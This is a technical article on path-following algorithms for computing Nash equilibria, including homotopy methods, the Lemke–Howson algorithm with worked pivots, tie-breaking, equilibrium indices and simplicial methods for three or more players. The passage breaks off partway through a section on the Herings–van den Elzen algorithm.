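# Path-following methods for computing Nash equilibria, and their cost on large game trees

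## Nash equilibrium and the idea of following a path

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Its central solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every finite game has at least one if the players may choose at random among their strategies. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that the proof is nonconstructive. It relies on a fixed-point theorem and does not show how to find an equilibrium.

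Path-following methods find a Nash equilibrium by starting with an altered version of the game whose equilibrium is obvious, then tracking the equilibrium as they remove the alteration. The best known is the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two players, which dates from 1964. Most of these methods take the game as a table of payoffs. Card games and other games with successive moves are more naturally represented as trees, and the corresponding payoff table can be exponentially larger than the tree.

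### Games, strategies and best responses

A game in normal form is a table that lists each player's payoff for every combination of choices. Each player has a finite list of pure strategies, and all players choose at once. Nash set up the n-person game this way in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. The survey *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory* (Herings and Peeters, 2006) illustrates several algorithms on the following two-player game, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

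| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 4, 0 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. At Top and Left the column player prefers Right, which pays 4 instead of 2. At Top and Right the row player prefers Bottom. At Bottom and Right the column player prefers Left, and at Bottom and Left the row player prefers Top. Any equilibrium must therefore involve random choice.

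A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. A player's mixed strategies form a simplex whose corners are the pure strategies, so two pure strategies give a line segment and three give a triangle. A player's payoff from a mixed strategy is the expected payoff, which is linear in that player's own probabilities when the other players' strategies are fixed. A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies, and a Nash equilibrium is a profile (one mixed strategy per player) in which every strategy is a best response to the rest.

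Because a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, a finite test can identify best responses. Let u be the highest payoff that any pure strategy earns against the opponents, and let uᵢ be the payoff of pure strategy i. A mixed strategy with probabilities xᵢ then earns u − Σ xᵢ(u − uᵢ). No term of the sum is negative, so the strategy earns u only if xᵢ = 0 wherever uᵢ < u. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) states this as the best-response condition, that a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy in its support is one. A player whose best response is mixed must therefore be indifferent among all the strategies in the mixture.

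In the example, let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Top earns the row player 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, and Bottom earns q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. The two are equal when q = 3/4. Left earns the column player 4 − 2p and Right earns 4p, and these are equal when p = 2/3. So the row player mixes (2/3, 1/3), the column player mixes (3/4, 1/4), and their expected payoffs are 7/4 and 8/3. There is no other equilibrium. Each player has only one best response to a pure strategy, so one player cannot mix in equilibrium while the other does not, and no pure profile is an equilibrium, as the table showed. Each player's probabilities come from the *other* player's payoffs.

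Numerical algorithms often stop at an approximation. An epsilon-equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than epsilon by changing only their own strategy. A well-supported epsilon-equilibrium is stricter, since every pure strategy a player uses with positive probability must earn within epsilon of the best. Suppose the column player always plays Left, so that Top earns 2 and Bottom earns 1. A row player who chooses Bottom one time in a hundred loses only 0.01 on average, but Bottom earns 1 less than Top. The row player's strategy therefore meets the first condition at epsilon = 0.01 but fails the second for any epsilon below 1. Every well-supported epsilon-equilibrium is also an epsilon-equilibrium but not the other way round, as *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) notes, so the same epsilon can mean different degrees of accuracy under the two definitions.

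### Why not try every support

With two players, finding an equilibrium is much easier once each player's support is known. All pure strategies in a support must earn the same payoff, and each player's probabilities must sum to one. These conditions are linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. A solution is an equilibrium if no probability is negative and no pure strategy outside a player's support earns that player more than those inside it.

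A wrong guess can fail either check. von Stengel gives a game with three rows and two columns in which the row player's payoffs are (3, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 6), and the column player's are (3, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). Suppose the row player's support consists of the first and third rows. To make those rows equally good, the column player must play each column with probability 1/2. Each of the two rows then earns 3, but the second row earns 3.5. To make the columns equally good, the row player would need probabilities of 3/2 and −1/2, which do not form a mixed strategy.

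The obvious algorithm tests every possible pair of supports. In a typical two-player game without special payoff ties, both players use equally many pure strategies in equilibrium, so only pairs of equal size need testing. A game with n strategies on each side has (2n choose n) − 1 such pairs (von Stengel 2002, *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*), a number that grows like 4ⁿ/√(πn). The game above has five. With ten strategies each there are 184,755, and with twenty each about 138 billion. QuantEcon's *support_enumeration* routine performs this search, but its developers recommend it only for small games.

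With three or more players, the expected payoff of a pure strategy contains products of the opponents' probabilities, so the equilibrium equations are polynomial rather than linear even when the supports are known.

### From an easy game to the given one

Path-following methods use continuity to avoid searching over supports. They construct a homotopy, a continuous family of problems with a parameter t that runs from 0 to 1. The family starts at t = 0 with a problem whose solution is obvious and ends at t = 1 with the target problem. For games, the simplest construction interpolates the payoffs, so each entry of the payoff table at t is (1 − t) times the starting entry plus t times the target entry.

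The path for the two-by-two game can be followed by hand. In the starting game, Top gives the row player 1 and Bottom gives 0, and Left gives the column player 1 and Right gives 0, whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is Top against Left. This pair remains an equilibrium as t grows to 1/3, where Left and Right both give the column player 4/3 against Top. With t fixed at 1/3, the column player's probability q of Left then falls from 1 to 1/4, where Bottom becomes as good as Top for the row player. As t increases beyond 1/3, both players mix. If p is the row player's probability of Top, the two indifference equations give p = (1 + 3t)/(6t) and q = 1 − 1/(4t). At t = 1 these equal 2/3 and 3/4, the equilibrium of the target game.

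A theorem that Felix Browder published in 1960 gives general conditions under which such a connection from start to target exists. It concerns fixed points, which are points that a function maps to themselves. Let S be a non-empty, compact (closed and bounded), convex set in m-dimensional space, and let H be a continuous function that assigns to every t in [0, 1] and every s in S a point H(t, s) in S. Then the set of all pairs (t, s) with s = H(t, s) contains a connected set that meets both t = 0 and t = 1. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the rule that maps each profile to the players' best responses. Since a player may have many best responses, that rule is set-valued, and Herings and Peeters use a 1974 extension by Andreu Mas-Colell that covers this case.

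The theorem has a short proof from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. Solan and Solan (2021), in *Browder's Theorem through Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, argue by contradiction. If no connected set of fixed points ran from one end to the other, the fixed points could be split into two disjoint closed sets, one containing all those at t = 0 and the other all those at t = 1. Take a continuous function g that equals 1 on the first set and on the whole side t = 0, and −1 on the second set and on the whole side t = 1. For a small enough δ, the map that sends (t, s) to (t + δg(t, s), H(t, s)) stays inside the domain. A fixed point of this map would need both s = H(t, s) and g = 0, but g is 1 or −1 wherever s = H(t, s). The map therefore has no fixed point, which contradicts Brouwer's theorem.

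A proof of this kind contains no procedure for getting from one end to the other, and the theorem does not guarantee a continuous path between them. Solan and Solan take S = [−1, 1] and H(t, s) = (1 − t)s + t·sin(1/t) for t > 0, with H(0, s) = s. For t > 0 the only fixed point is sin(1/t), which oscillates between −1 and 1 infinitely often as t approaches 0, while at t = 0 every point of S is fixed. The set of all these fixed points is connected, but no continuous curve within it joins the points at t = 0 to those at t > 0. Connectedness does guarantee a finite chain of approximate fixed points from start to target, each as close to the next as one likes, as Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) observe in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*.

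### Why the solutions normally form a curve

Such wild sets are exceptional, as a count of equations and unknowns shows. If the problem is written as N equations in N unknowns x, adding t as an unknown gives a system H(x, t) = 0 with N equations in N + 1 unknowns. This normally leaves one degree of freedom, so the solutions form a curve. The same count holds for a game with fixed supports. The unknowns are the probabilities in the supports, one equilibrium payoff per player, and t. There is one equation for each strategy in a support and one for each player's probabilities to sum to one, so there is exactly one more unknown than equations. When a strategy enters or leaves a support, a new system applies and the curve may have a kink, as at t = 1/3 above.

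"Normally" has a precise meaning here. Let s measure progress along the curve. Differentiating H(x(s), t(s)) = 0 gives

(∂H/∂x)·x′(s) + (∂H/∂t)·t′(s) = 0,

a system of N linear equations for the N + 1 rates of change. If the matrix of derivatives has full rank N at every solution, these equations fix the direction of travel up to a choice of forwards or backwards. Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2010), in *A User's Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method*, list what this condition excludes, given enough smoothness: isolated solutions, branching points and curves that suddenly stop. Closed loops remain possible, as do curves that begin and end on the same side and curves that run off to infinity. Probabilities cannot run off to infinity, and if the starting problem has a single solution, the curve that begins there has nowhere on the side t = 0 to return to.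 It must end at t = 1. Amster (2021), in *On a theorem by Browder*, cites the corresponding result for fixed points: for almost all smooth functions, in the sense of an open and dense set of them, every connected piece that meets t = 0 is an arc.

An arc need not move steadily towards t = 1, however. Borkovsky and colleagues give an example with a single unknown, the equation

46.154x³ − 96.923x² + 67.5x − 15.289 = t/(1 + t⁴).

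At t = 0 the solution is x = 0.5. It rises with t to about x = 0.65 at t ≈ 0.31, where the curve turns back and t falls to about 0.29 while x climbs to 0.75. After a second turn the curve goes on to t = 1. At t = 0.3 there are three solutions: 0.610, 0.707 and 0.783. Suppose a program raises t in small steps and each time looks for a solution near the last one. Just past the first turn there is no solution near 0.65, and the only remaining one is at about 0.80. With one unknown the program might find that solution by chance, but with hundreds it would have no indication of where to look.

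A path-following method avoids this problem by moving along the curve itself instead of steadily increasing t, so t can rise, stand still or fall. At a turn, t′(s) is zero, but the equations for the direction still have a solution, so the method can continue. Goldberg and colleagues construct problems in which the path reverses direction exponentially many times.

### Door in, door out

The convergence argument has a purely combinatorial form that needs no derivatives. Herings and Peeters explain it as a walk through a haunted house with finitely many rooms, each with at most two doors, and a single entrance from outside. A visitor comes in through the entrance and cannot turn back because a ghost is behind. The visitor leaves each room by its second door until reaching a room with only one, where the walk ends.

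The walk must end. There are finitely many rooms, so an endless walk would eventually enter some room for a second time. When this first happens, the visitor has already used both doors of that room, one to come in and one to leave. The visitor could return through one of them only from outside the house or from a room already entered twice, and neither is possible. The room would therefore need a third door, which it does not have.

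In a game, a room is a stretch of the path on which the supports and the best responses stay the same, and a door is a point where one of them changes. The hand calculation above passed through three rooms. Both players play a pure strategy in the first, only the column player mixes in the second, and both mix in the third. The third room has a single door and contains the target equilibrium. A degenerate game has payoff ties that make the next step ambiguous, so a room may have a third door, and the algorithm then needs a rule for breaking the tie.

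The same argument shows that the number of one-door rooms is odd. The path from the entrance ends in one of them. A walk that starts in any other one-door room must end in yet another, because the room reached from the entrance is already the end of a different path. These other rooms therefore come in pairs, which makes the total odd. Applied to the Lemke–Howson algorithm, this shows that a two-player game without degeneracy has an odd number of equilibria.

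A path-following algorithm needs only its current state to find the next step, so it can work with a small part of the problem at a time and still arrive at an equilibrium of the whole game. But the argument limits the length of the path only by the number of states the algorithm could visit, which can be exponential in the size of the game. Whether the method is practical therefore depends on how much computation each step takes and how many steps there are.

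## Exact pivoting in two-player games

In a two-player game, the payoff of each pure strategy is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the path to an equilibrium consists of straight segments. A computer can calculate exactly where each segment ends, so it needs no step size and, with whole-number arithmetic, makes no rounding error. Lemke and Howson (1964) gave the first algorithm of this kind in *Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games*. (A bimatrix game is a two-player game with one payoff matrix per player.) Their proof holds over any ordered field, such as the rational numbers. A game with rational payoffs therefore has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, as Daskalakis notes in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*.

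### Equilibrium as a linear complementarity problem

By the best-response condition, every pure strategy in an equilibrium either has probability zero or earns the highest payoff. Let xᵢ be the probability of the row player's strategy i, and let rᵢ be its shortfall, the amount by which its payoff falls below the best available. Then xᵢ ≥ 0, rᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢrᵢ = 0. The column player's probabilities yⱼ and shortfalls sⱼ satisfy the same conditions. Together these conditions form a linear complementarity problem, which is a system of linear equations in nonnegative variables that come in pairs, with at least one variable in each pair equal to zero.

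The two equilibrium payoffs are also unknown, but a change of scale removes them. If all payoffs are positive, which adding a constant can ensure, one can divide each player's probabilities by the opponent's best payoff, so that the best payoff becomes 1. For the running game of Top, Bottom, Left and Right, this gives

2y₁ + y₂ + r₁ = 1 (Top)

y₁ + 4y₂ + r₂ = 1 (Bottom)

2x₁ + 4x₂ + s₁ = 1 (Left)

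4x₁ + s₂ = 1 (Right)

with x₁r₁ = x₂r₂ = y₁s₁ = y₂s₂ = 0. To recover the probabilities, divide x₁ and x₂ by their sum, and y₁ and y₂ by theirs.

There are four equations and eight variables. Setting four variables to zero normally leaves one solution, which is a corner of the feasible region. Setting only three to zero leaves a line that ends where some other variable reaches zero. A path that always keeps three variables at zero therefore runs along straight edges from corner to corner. The edges are straight because the payoffs are linear. *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* (2025) extends the construction to games whose strategies are positive semidefinite matrices. There the pairing still changes only at finitely many points, but the pieces between them are curves, which a program has to trace numerically.

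### Labels

In a 1974 note, Lloyd Shapley gave the algorithm a geometric form that needs almost no algebra. Every pure strategy of either player is a label. A mixed strategy has the labels of the player's own pure strategies that it does not use and of the opposing pure strategies that are best responses to it. In the equations above, having a label means that one member of the corresponding pair is zero.

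In the running game, p is the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Left is a best response when p is at most 2/3, and Right when p is at least 2/3. Top is a best response when q is at least 3/4, and Bottom when q is at most 3/4. The points with two labels are listed below. The artificial points in the first line have all the x or all the y variables set to zero, so they are not mixed strategies.

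| Row player's point | Labels | Column player's point | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| artificial point | Top, Bottom | artificial point | Left, Right |
| p = 0 | Top, Left | q = 0 | Left, Bottom |
| p = 2/3 | Left, Right | q = 3/4 | Top, Bottom |
| p = 1 | Bottom, Right | q = 1 | Right, Top |

A profile is an equilibrium exactly when its two points together have every label. If a label is missing, some pure strategy has positive probability but is not a best response, which violates the best-response condition. Among the mixed strategies in the table, only the pair p = 2/3 and q = 3/4 has all four labels.

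One could search for equilibria by checking all pairs of corners. According to von Stengel, this search grows as about 2.6ⁿ for a game with n strategies per player, compared with about 4ⁿ for trying pairs of supports. The Lemke–Howson algorithm visits only the corners on one path.

### The Lemke–Howson path

The two artificial points together have all four labels, so they form an "artificial equilibrium", where the algorithm starts. It then allows one label, here Top, to be missing.

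1. The row player's point leaves the artificial point along the only edge that gives up Top, and arrives at p = 1, where it acquires the label Right. The column player's point already has Right, so that label is now duplicated.
2. The column player's point gives up Right and moves to q = 0. It acquires Bottom, which the row player's point also has.
3. The row player's point gives up Bottom. It keeps Right while p slides from 1 down to 2/3, where it acquires Left.
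4. The column player's point gives up Left. It keeps Bottom while q slides from 0 up to 3/4, where it acquires Top. No label is missing any more, and the profile ((2/3, 1/3), (3/4, 1/4)) is the equilibrium.

The same procedure works in every nondegenerate game, in which no mixed strategy with k pure strategies in its support has more than k pure best responses. In such a game with m rows and n columns, the row player's corners have m labels each and the column player's have n. A pair of corners that lacks only Top has m + n places for m + n − 1 different labels, so exactly one label appears twice. Dropping the duplicate from either player's corner gives two possible moves, one back along the edge just travelled and the other onward. From a pair with all the labels, the only move along the path is to drop Top.

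These pairs form paths and cycles, and the endpoints of the paths are the equilibria and the artificial equilibrium. The path that starts at the artificial equilibrium must therefore end at an equilibrium. Since each path has two endpoints, the number of equilibria is odd. Savani, in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, constructs games in which the path from the artificial equilibrium is exponentially long whichever label is missing.

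### What the computer does at each step

A program stores the linear system instead of the table of corners, and exchanges one variable for another in an operation called a pivot. At the artificial equilibrium, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ are all zero and the four shortfalls are all 1. To give up the label Top, we let x₁ grow. The equation for Left gives s₁ = 0 at x₁ = 1/2, and the equation for Right gives s₂ = 0 at x₁ = 1/4, so s₂ reaches zero first. Comparing these limits on x₁ is called the minimum ratio test.

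The partner of s₂ is y₂, so y₂ grows next. It can grow to 1 under the Top equation but only to 1/4 under the Bottom equation, so r₂ reaches zero first, at y₂ = 1/4. Then x₂, the partner of r₂, grows. The Right equation does not contain x₂, so x₁ stays at 1/4, and s₁ reaches zero at x₂ = 1/8. The last variable to grow is y₁, the partner of s₁. The Bottom equation gives y₂ = (1 − y₁)/4, and the Top equation then gives r₁ = 3/4 − 7y₁/4, which is zero at y₁ = 3/7. The algorithm stops because r₁ is the partner of x₁, the variable that began the path.

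The result is x = (1/4, 1/8) and y = (3/7, 1/7), with sums 3/8 and 4/7. Dividing each vector by its sum gives the equilibrium strategies (2/3, 1/3) and (3/4, 1/4). The equilibrium payoffs are the reciprocals of the sums, 8/3 for the column player and 7/4 for the row player.

The simplex method for linear programming uses the same pivots, but it chooses the growing variable to improve an objective, whereas Lemke–Howson always chooses the partner of the variable that has just reached zero. Von Stengel explains that a program can store every entry as an integer over one common denominator, the determinant of the current system. This requires integers of unlimited length but avoids rounding and the slow cancellation of fractions.

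### The path as a shrinking bonus

Lemke–Howson can be interpreted as a homotopy, although the steps above never alter the game. Herings and Peeters credit this interpretation to Robert Wilson. Wherever the label Top is missing, the row player plays Top although it earns less than the best response. If the row player receives a bonus for playing Top, whatever the column player does, and the bonus exactly covers the difference, then Top is a best response and the profile is an equilibrium of the altered game.

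In the running game Top earns 1 + q and Bottom earns 4 − 3q, so a bonus of 3 − 4q for Top makes them equally good. With any bonus above 3, Top is better against every strategy of the column player, and the only equilibrium is Top against Right. When the bonus falls to 3, Bottom becomes equally good, and the bonus stays at 3 while the row player's mix moves from p = 1 to p = 2/3. Left then becomes as good as Right, q rises, and the bonus falls as 3 − 4q until it reaches 0 at q = 3/4, where the altered game is the original one. In general, a starting bonus slightly larger than the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs is sufficient. On some paths the bonus rises again for a time.

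Herings and Peeters describe a second homotopy that follows the same path. It keeps the payoffs fixed and requires the row player to play Top with probability at least 1 − t. At t = 0 the profile is again Top against Right. As t rises to 1/3, p falls to 2/3. The column player's mix then moves to q = 3/4, after which the restriction has no effect.

### Starting from any mixed profile

Lemke–Howson can begin only at a pure strategy and the best response to it. Van den Elzen and Talman (1991), in *A Procedure for Finding Nash Equilibria in Bi-Matrix Games*, allow any starting profile to which each player has a unique best response. At stage t, both players must play their starting mixed strategies with weight 1 − t and may place the remaining weight t freely. In equilibrium, this free weight goes only to best responses. The players must play the starting profile at t = 0 and are unrestricted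 at t = 1.

At the starting profile ((4/5, 1/5), (2/5, 3/5)) in the running game, Top earns 1.4 and Bottom 2.8, while Left earns 2.4 and Right 3.2. Free weight therefore goes to Bottom and Right, so p = 4(1 − t)/5 and q = 2(1 − t)/5.

At t = 1/6, p has fallen to 2/3 and q to 1/3, and Left and Right earn the same. With t fixed at 1/6, the column player's free weight moves from Right to Left, which raises q from 1/3 to 1/2. Then t rises again, with free weight on Bottom and Left. At t = 7/12, q reaches 3/4 and Top becomes as good as Bottom. By now p is only 1/3, well past its equilibrium value. With t fixed at 7/12, the row player moves free weight from Bottom to Top until p = 2/3, where Left and Right are equally good again. Both players are now indifferent, so this is the equilibrium ((2/3, 1/3), (3/4, 1/4)), and it does not change while t completes its rise to 1. (Herings and Peeters, whose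 example this is, misprint the row player's final mix as (1/3, 2/3) in one sentence.)

Each segment of the path is again straight and takes one pivot. Van den Elzen and Talman interpret the path as an adjustment process in which each player cuts all inferior strategies in the same proportion and shifts the weight to whatever is currently optimal. A strategy's share can grow once it becomes optimal, and an optimal strategy whose share falls to the common minimum can become inferior again. They showed in 1999 that the path coincides with that of John Harsanyi's linear tracing procedure, a model of how players revise prior beliefs. According to von Stengel, most path-following methods for two players, including this one, are special cases of an algorithm that Carlton Lemke published in 1965. Lemke's algorithm adds one variable to the linear complementarity problem and pivots until that variable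 returns to zero.

### Ties

Suppose the row player earns 1 at (Top, Left) and 0 elsewhere, while the column player earns 1 at (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) and 0 elsewhere. Both of the row player's strategies earn 0 against Right, so Right has two best responses and the game is degenerate. One equilibrium is (Top, Left). There are infinitely many others, in which the column player plays Right and the row player plays Top with probability at most 1/2. Van den Elzen and Talman discuss a game with this pattern of equilibria.

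Suppose Lemke–Howson runs with Bottom as the missing label. The row player's point moves to Bottom, then the column player's point moves to Right, where it meets the labels Top and Bottom at once. If the algorithm takes Bottom, the missing label, it stops at Bottom against Right. If it takes Top, it continues and ends at Top against Left. In larger games, an inconsistent choice at such points could also make the algorithm cycle.

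The lexicographic rule makes the choice consistent. It works as if ε were added to the right-hand side of the first equation, ε² to that of the second, and so on, for some tiny positive ε. Each side then changes by a different amount, so exact ties disappear, while comparisons that were already strict keep their results. After 1 is added to all payoffs to make them positive, the two equations in the example both limit y₂ to 1. Under the rule, the Top equation limits it to 1 + ε and the Bottom equation to 1 + ε². The second limit is smaller, so the algorithm takes Bottom and stops. If the two rows were listed in the opposite order, it would take Top. The order in which the strategies are numbered can thus decide which equilibrium the program reports.

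A program never has to choose a value for ε. It compares the ordinary ratios first and breaks ties by comparing the coefficients of ε, then those of ε², and so on. It can read all these numbers off the current system. With this rule, the algorithm ends at an equilibrium in every two-player game, including degenerate ones.

Of the two possible results in the example, only Top against Left is a perfect equilibrium, meaning it is the limit of profiles in which every strategy has positive probability and the probabilities of inferior strategies shrink to zero. Bottom is a best response to Right, but Top is strictly better if there is any chance that the column player plays Left by mistake. Van den Elzen and Talman prove that their method always ends at a perfect equilibrium if the starting profile gives every strategy positive probability. Before t = 1, each inferior strategy keeps a share 1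 − t of its starting probability, so if the path ends with some strategies unplayed, the inferior strategies already have shrinking positive probabilities on its last segment. Their method also tolerates more ties than Lemke–Howson because it needs uniqueness only along the path it follows. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2000) extended the approach to game trees in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*.

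### Which equilibria each method can reach

Neither method finds all the equilibria of a game, and part of the reason involves the index, +1 or −1, that Shapley assigned to each equilibrium of a nondegenerate game. The index is the sign of the determinant of a matrix whose columns are the coefficients of the inequalities that hold with equality at a completely labelled pair of corners, in the order of their labels. By convention, the artificial equilibrium has index −1.

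Von Stengel shows that each pivot reverses the sign of the determinant by replacing one column. To continue, the algorithm must drop the duplicate label, which amounts to swapping two columns and restores the sign. No swap follows the last pivot, so the two ends of a path have opposite indices. Every path from the artificial equilibrium, which has index −1, therefore ends at an equilibrium of index +1. A nondegenerate game has r equilibria of index +1 and r − 1 of index −1, for some r ≥ 1.

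The three-by-two game from the discussion of supports has three equilibria. Lemke–Howson finds the pure equilibrium of the first row against the first column when the first row is the missing label, and ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)) when the second row is. The remaining equilibrium, ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)), has index −1. The algorithm reaches it when restarted at the pure equilibrium with the second row as the missing label. Along this path, the second row's bonus rises from 0 to 1, stays there while the row player's mix changes, and returns to 0 at the new equilibrium.

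Restarting Lemke–Howson with a different missing label does not always find another equilibrium. Shapley's note contains a symmetric three-by-three game by Wilson. The first strategy earns 0, 3 or 0 against the opponent's first, second or third, the second earns 2, 2 or 0, and the third earns 3, 0 or 1. Whichever label is missing, the algorithm ends with both players on the third strategy. The game has two more equilibria, in which both players mix (1/3, 2/3, 0) or both mix (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), but the paths from each lead only to the other.

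Van den Elzen and Talman's method reaches the first of these in a single step. If both players start at their second strategy, the best response for each is the first, and the weight on it rises to 1/3. The method can also find equilibria of index −1. Once it has found two equilibria of index +1 from different starting profiles, it reuses the starting profile that led to the first, but begins at the second equilibrium with t = 1 and follows the path backwards. Van den Elzen and Talman demonstrate this in a two-by-two game whose row payoffs are (4, 0) and (−1, 3) and whose column payoffs are (4, −3) and (2, 4). The starting profile is ((1/8, 7/8), (1/2, 1/2)), and the path begins at the second row against the second column. First t falls to 1/4, where the two rows tie, and then the row player's mix shifts until play reaches the mixed equilibrium ((2/9, 7/9), (3/8, 5/8)).

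Because the starting point can be chosen freely, van den Elzen and Talman stated that their method could in principle find every equilibrium of index +1. Balthasar (2009), in *Geometry and equilibria in bimatrix games*, disproved this with a class of games in which the method cannot find some equilibrium of index +1 from any starting point. The games are generic, so the failure does not depend on payoff ties and persists under small changes to the payoffs. They include coordination games, in which the players do best by matching each other's choices. In these, the method misses the equilibrium in which both players mix over all their strategies.

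## Simplicial methods for three or more players

In games with three or more players, payoffs contain products of probabilities, so the pieces of the path are curves, and a linear pivot cannot move from one end of a curve to the other. A program can either solve the polynomial equations that determine the ends of each curve or, as simplicial methods do, alter the payoffs slightly so that the pieces become straight.

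### A third player in the running game

Suppose a third player joins the game of Top, Bottom, Left and Right and chooses between East and West. East leaves the row and column players' payoffs unchanged. West changes only the row player's payoff at Top and Left, from 2 to 6. The third player earns 1 from East whatever the others do, and earns 3 from West at Top and Left and 0 otherwise.

Let c be the probability of West. Top now earns the row player 1 + q + 4qc, which contains the product qc, while Bottom still earns 4 − 3q. The row player is indifferent when q = 3/(4 + 4c). As c rises from 0 to 1/2, q falls from 3/4 to 1/2 along a curve. At c = 1/4 it is 0.6, where a straight line would give 0.625. The column player's payoffs are unchanged, so p stays at 2/3. West earns the third player 3pq = 2q and East earns 1, so the third player is indifferent when q = 1/2. The only equilibrium is therefore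 p = 2/3, q = 1/2 and c = 1/2.

The probabilities in this example are fractions, but some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have only irrational equilibria, which arithmetic on fractions cannot compute exactly.

### Adding players one at a time

Joachim Rosenmüller and Robert Wilson separately extended the Lemke–Howson algorithm to any number of players in 1971. Their method fixes a pure strategy for every player except one and finds that player's best response. It then frees a second player and follows a path to an equilibrium between the two. It continues in this way until all the players are free.

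In the example, suppose the column player starts on Right and the third player on East. The row player's best response is Bottom. Once free, the column player would earn 4 more from Left, so a bonus of 4 for Right keeps the profile in equilibrium. Along the path, q rises from 0 to 3/4, where Top becomes as good as Bottom, and then p rises from 0 to 2/3, where the bonus reaches zero. This is the familiar equilibrium ((2/3, 1/3), (3/4, 1/4)). Against this equilibrium, West earns the third player 3/2, so the bonus for East starts at 1/2. The path then follows the curve q = 3/(4 + 4c), and the bonus, 2q − 1, reaches zero at c = 1/2.

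The method sometimes has to go back a level. The path with three free players may return to a point where the third player uses only the original fixed strategy but the other two are at a different equilibrium of their smaller game. The method then fixes the third player again, follows the path from this equilibrium to another one, and frees the third player there. If there are no ties, every position has one way in and one way out, including the moves between levels, so by the door-in, door-out argument the walk can end only at an equilibrium of the full game.

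Herings and Peeters point out that this proved that a path exists but gave no numerical method for following its curves. *A Path-following Polynomial Equations Systems Approach for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Fargier, Jourdan and Sabbadin, 2022) gave the first detailed description that a programmer could implement. Their code is available in the GTNash software package.

Their program describes each stretch of the path by two sets, the strategies with probability zero and the strategies that are best responses. To find where a stretch ends, it tries every way of adding one strategy to either set. Each addition gives a system of polynomial equations, and in a nondegenerate game only one of these systems has a solution that satisfies all the other conditions. The program solves the systems with Gröbner bases, which rewrite polynomial equations in an equivalent form that is easier to solve.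 It stores probabilities exactly, as roots of polynomials, so it can distinguish exact ties from near ties. When a tie allows several continuations, the program explores them one at a time and backtracks from those that reach no new points. If the equations have a continuum of solutions instead of a single point, the program perturbs the payoffs at random and computes an approximate equilibrium instead.

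Fargier and colleagues compared the program with an improved form of support enumeration, which tries small supports first and skips those that contain dominated strategies. They generated 100 games for each combination of three to seven players and two to four strategies, and allowed five minutes per run. A preliminary search for pure equilibria left between 10 and 40 games in each group. Path-following was more efficient when players had at least three strategies. With two strategies, support enumeration was better for up to six players, and the methods performed about equally for seven.

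These games are small. One with five players and three strategies each has 243 cells. Their worst-case bound allows the path in such a game to visit up to 15 × 2¹⁵ = 491,520 states while all five players are free, although they report that paths are often short in practice. The algebra at each step is the more serious limit, because the computation it requires is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the number of players.

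### Making the path straight

Simplicial methods avoid polynomial equations by dividing the strategy space into small simplices. A d-dimensional simplex has d + 1 corners, and each of its facets is the simplex formed by all but one of them. A triangle's facets are its three edges, and a tetrahedron's are its four triangles. A triangulation divides a region into simplices so that any two either do not meet or intersect in a common face. Every facet inside the region therefore belongs to exactly two simplices, and every facet on the boundary to exactly one, so the simplices can serve as rooms and the facets as doors.

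The method calculates the payoffs exactly at the corners of each simplex and interpolates linearly between them. In the three-player example, Top earns 2.5 at q = c = 1/2 and 6 at q = c = 1. Halfway along the edge between these points, interpolation gives 4.25, but the true payoff is 4. Moving the second corner to q = c = 3/4 halves the length of the edge and reduces the error at its midpoint from 1/4 to 1/16. Within each simplex, the path of the approximate problem is a straight segment, which a pivot can cross exactly. Herings and Peeters write that simplicial methods "exactly follow approximate solution curves".

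Herbert Scarf introduced this kind of search in 1967 with an algorithm that approximates a fixed point of a continuous function. He used the Lemke–Howson argument to show that a walk through a finite grid must end. In 1973 Garcia, Lemke and Lüthi used simplicial approximation to turn the path of Rosenmüller and Wilson into a numerical algorithm for games. Gerard van der Laan and Dolf Talman made the search more efficient in 1982 by working directly on the players' strategy sets, and their method can start from any profile. They developed the approach further with Ludo van der Heyden in 1987. Their algorithms begin at a single point and use simplices whose dimension grows and shrinks, so much of the search takes place in low dimensions.

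### The algorithm of Herings and van den Elzen

These methods find an approximate equilibrium, but their paths have no particular meaning in game theory. In *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure*, Herings and van den Elzen (1998) apply the simplicial idea to the linear tracing procedure, Harsanyi's model of belief revision. Its path starts from a fixed profile called the prior. At stage t, each strategy's payoff is t times what it earns against the current profile plus 1 − t times what it earns against the prior. At t = 0 the players respond to the prior, and at t = 1 they play the original game.

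The algorithm triangulates the set of all pairs of t and a mixed profile. For two players with two strategies each, this set is a cube with coordinates t, p and q. Halving each side gives 27 grid points, and the triangulation that Herings and van den Elzen use divides the cube into 48 tetrahedra.

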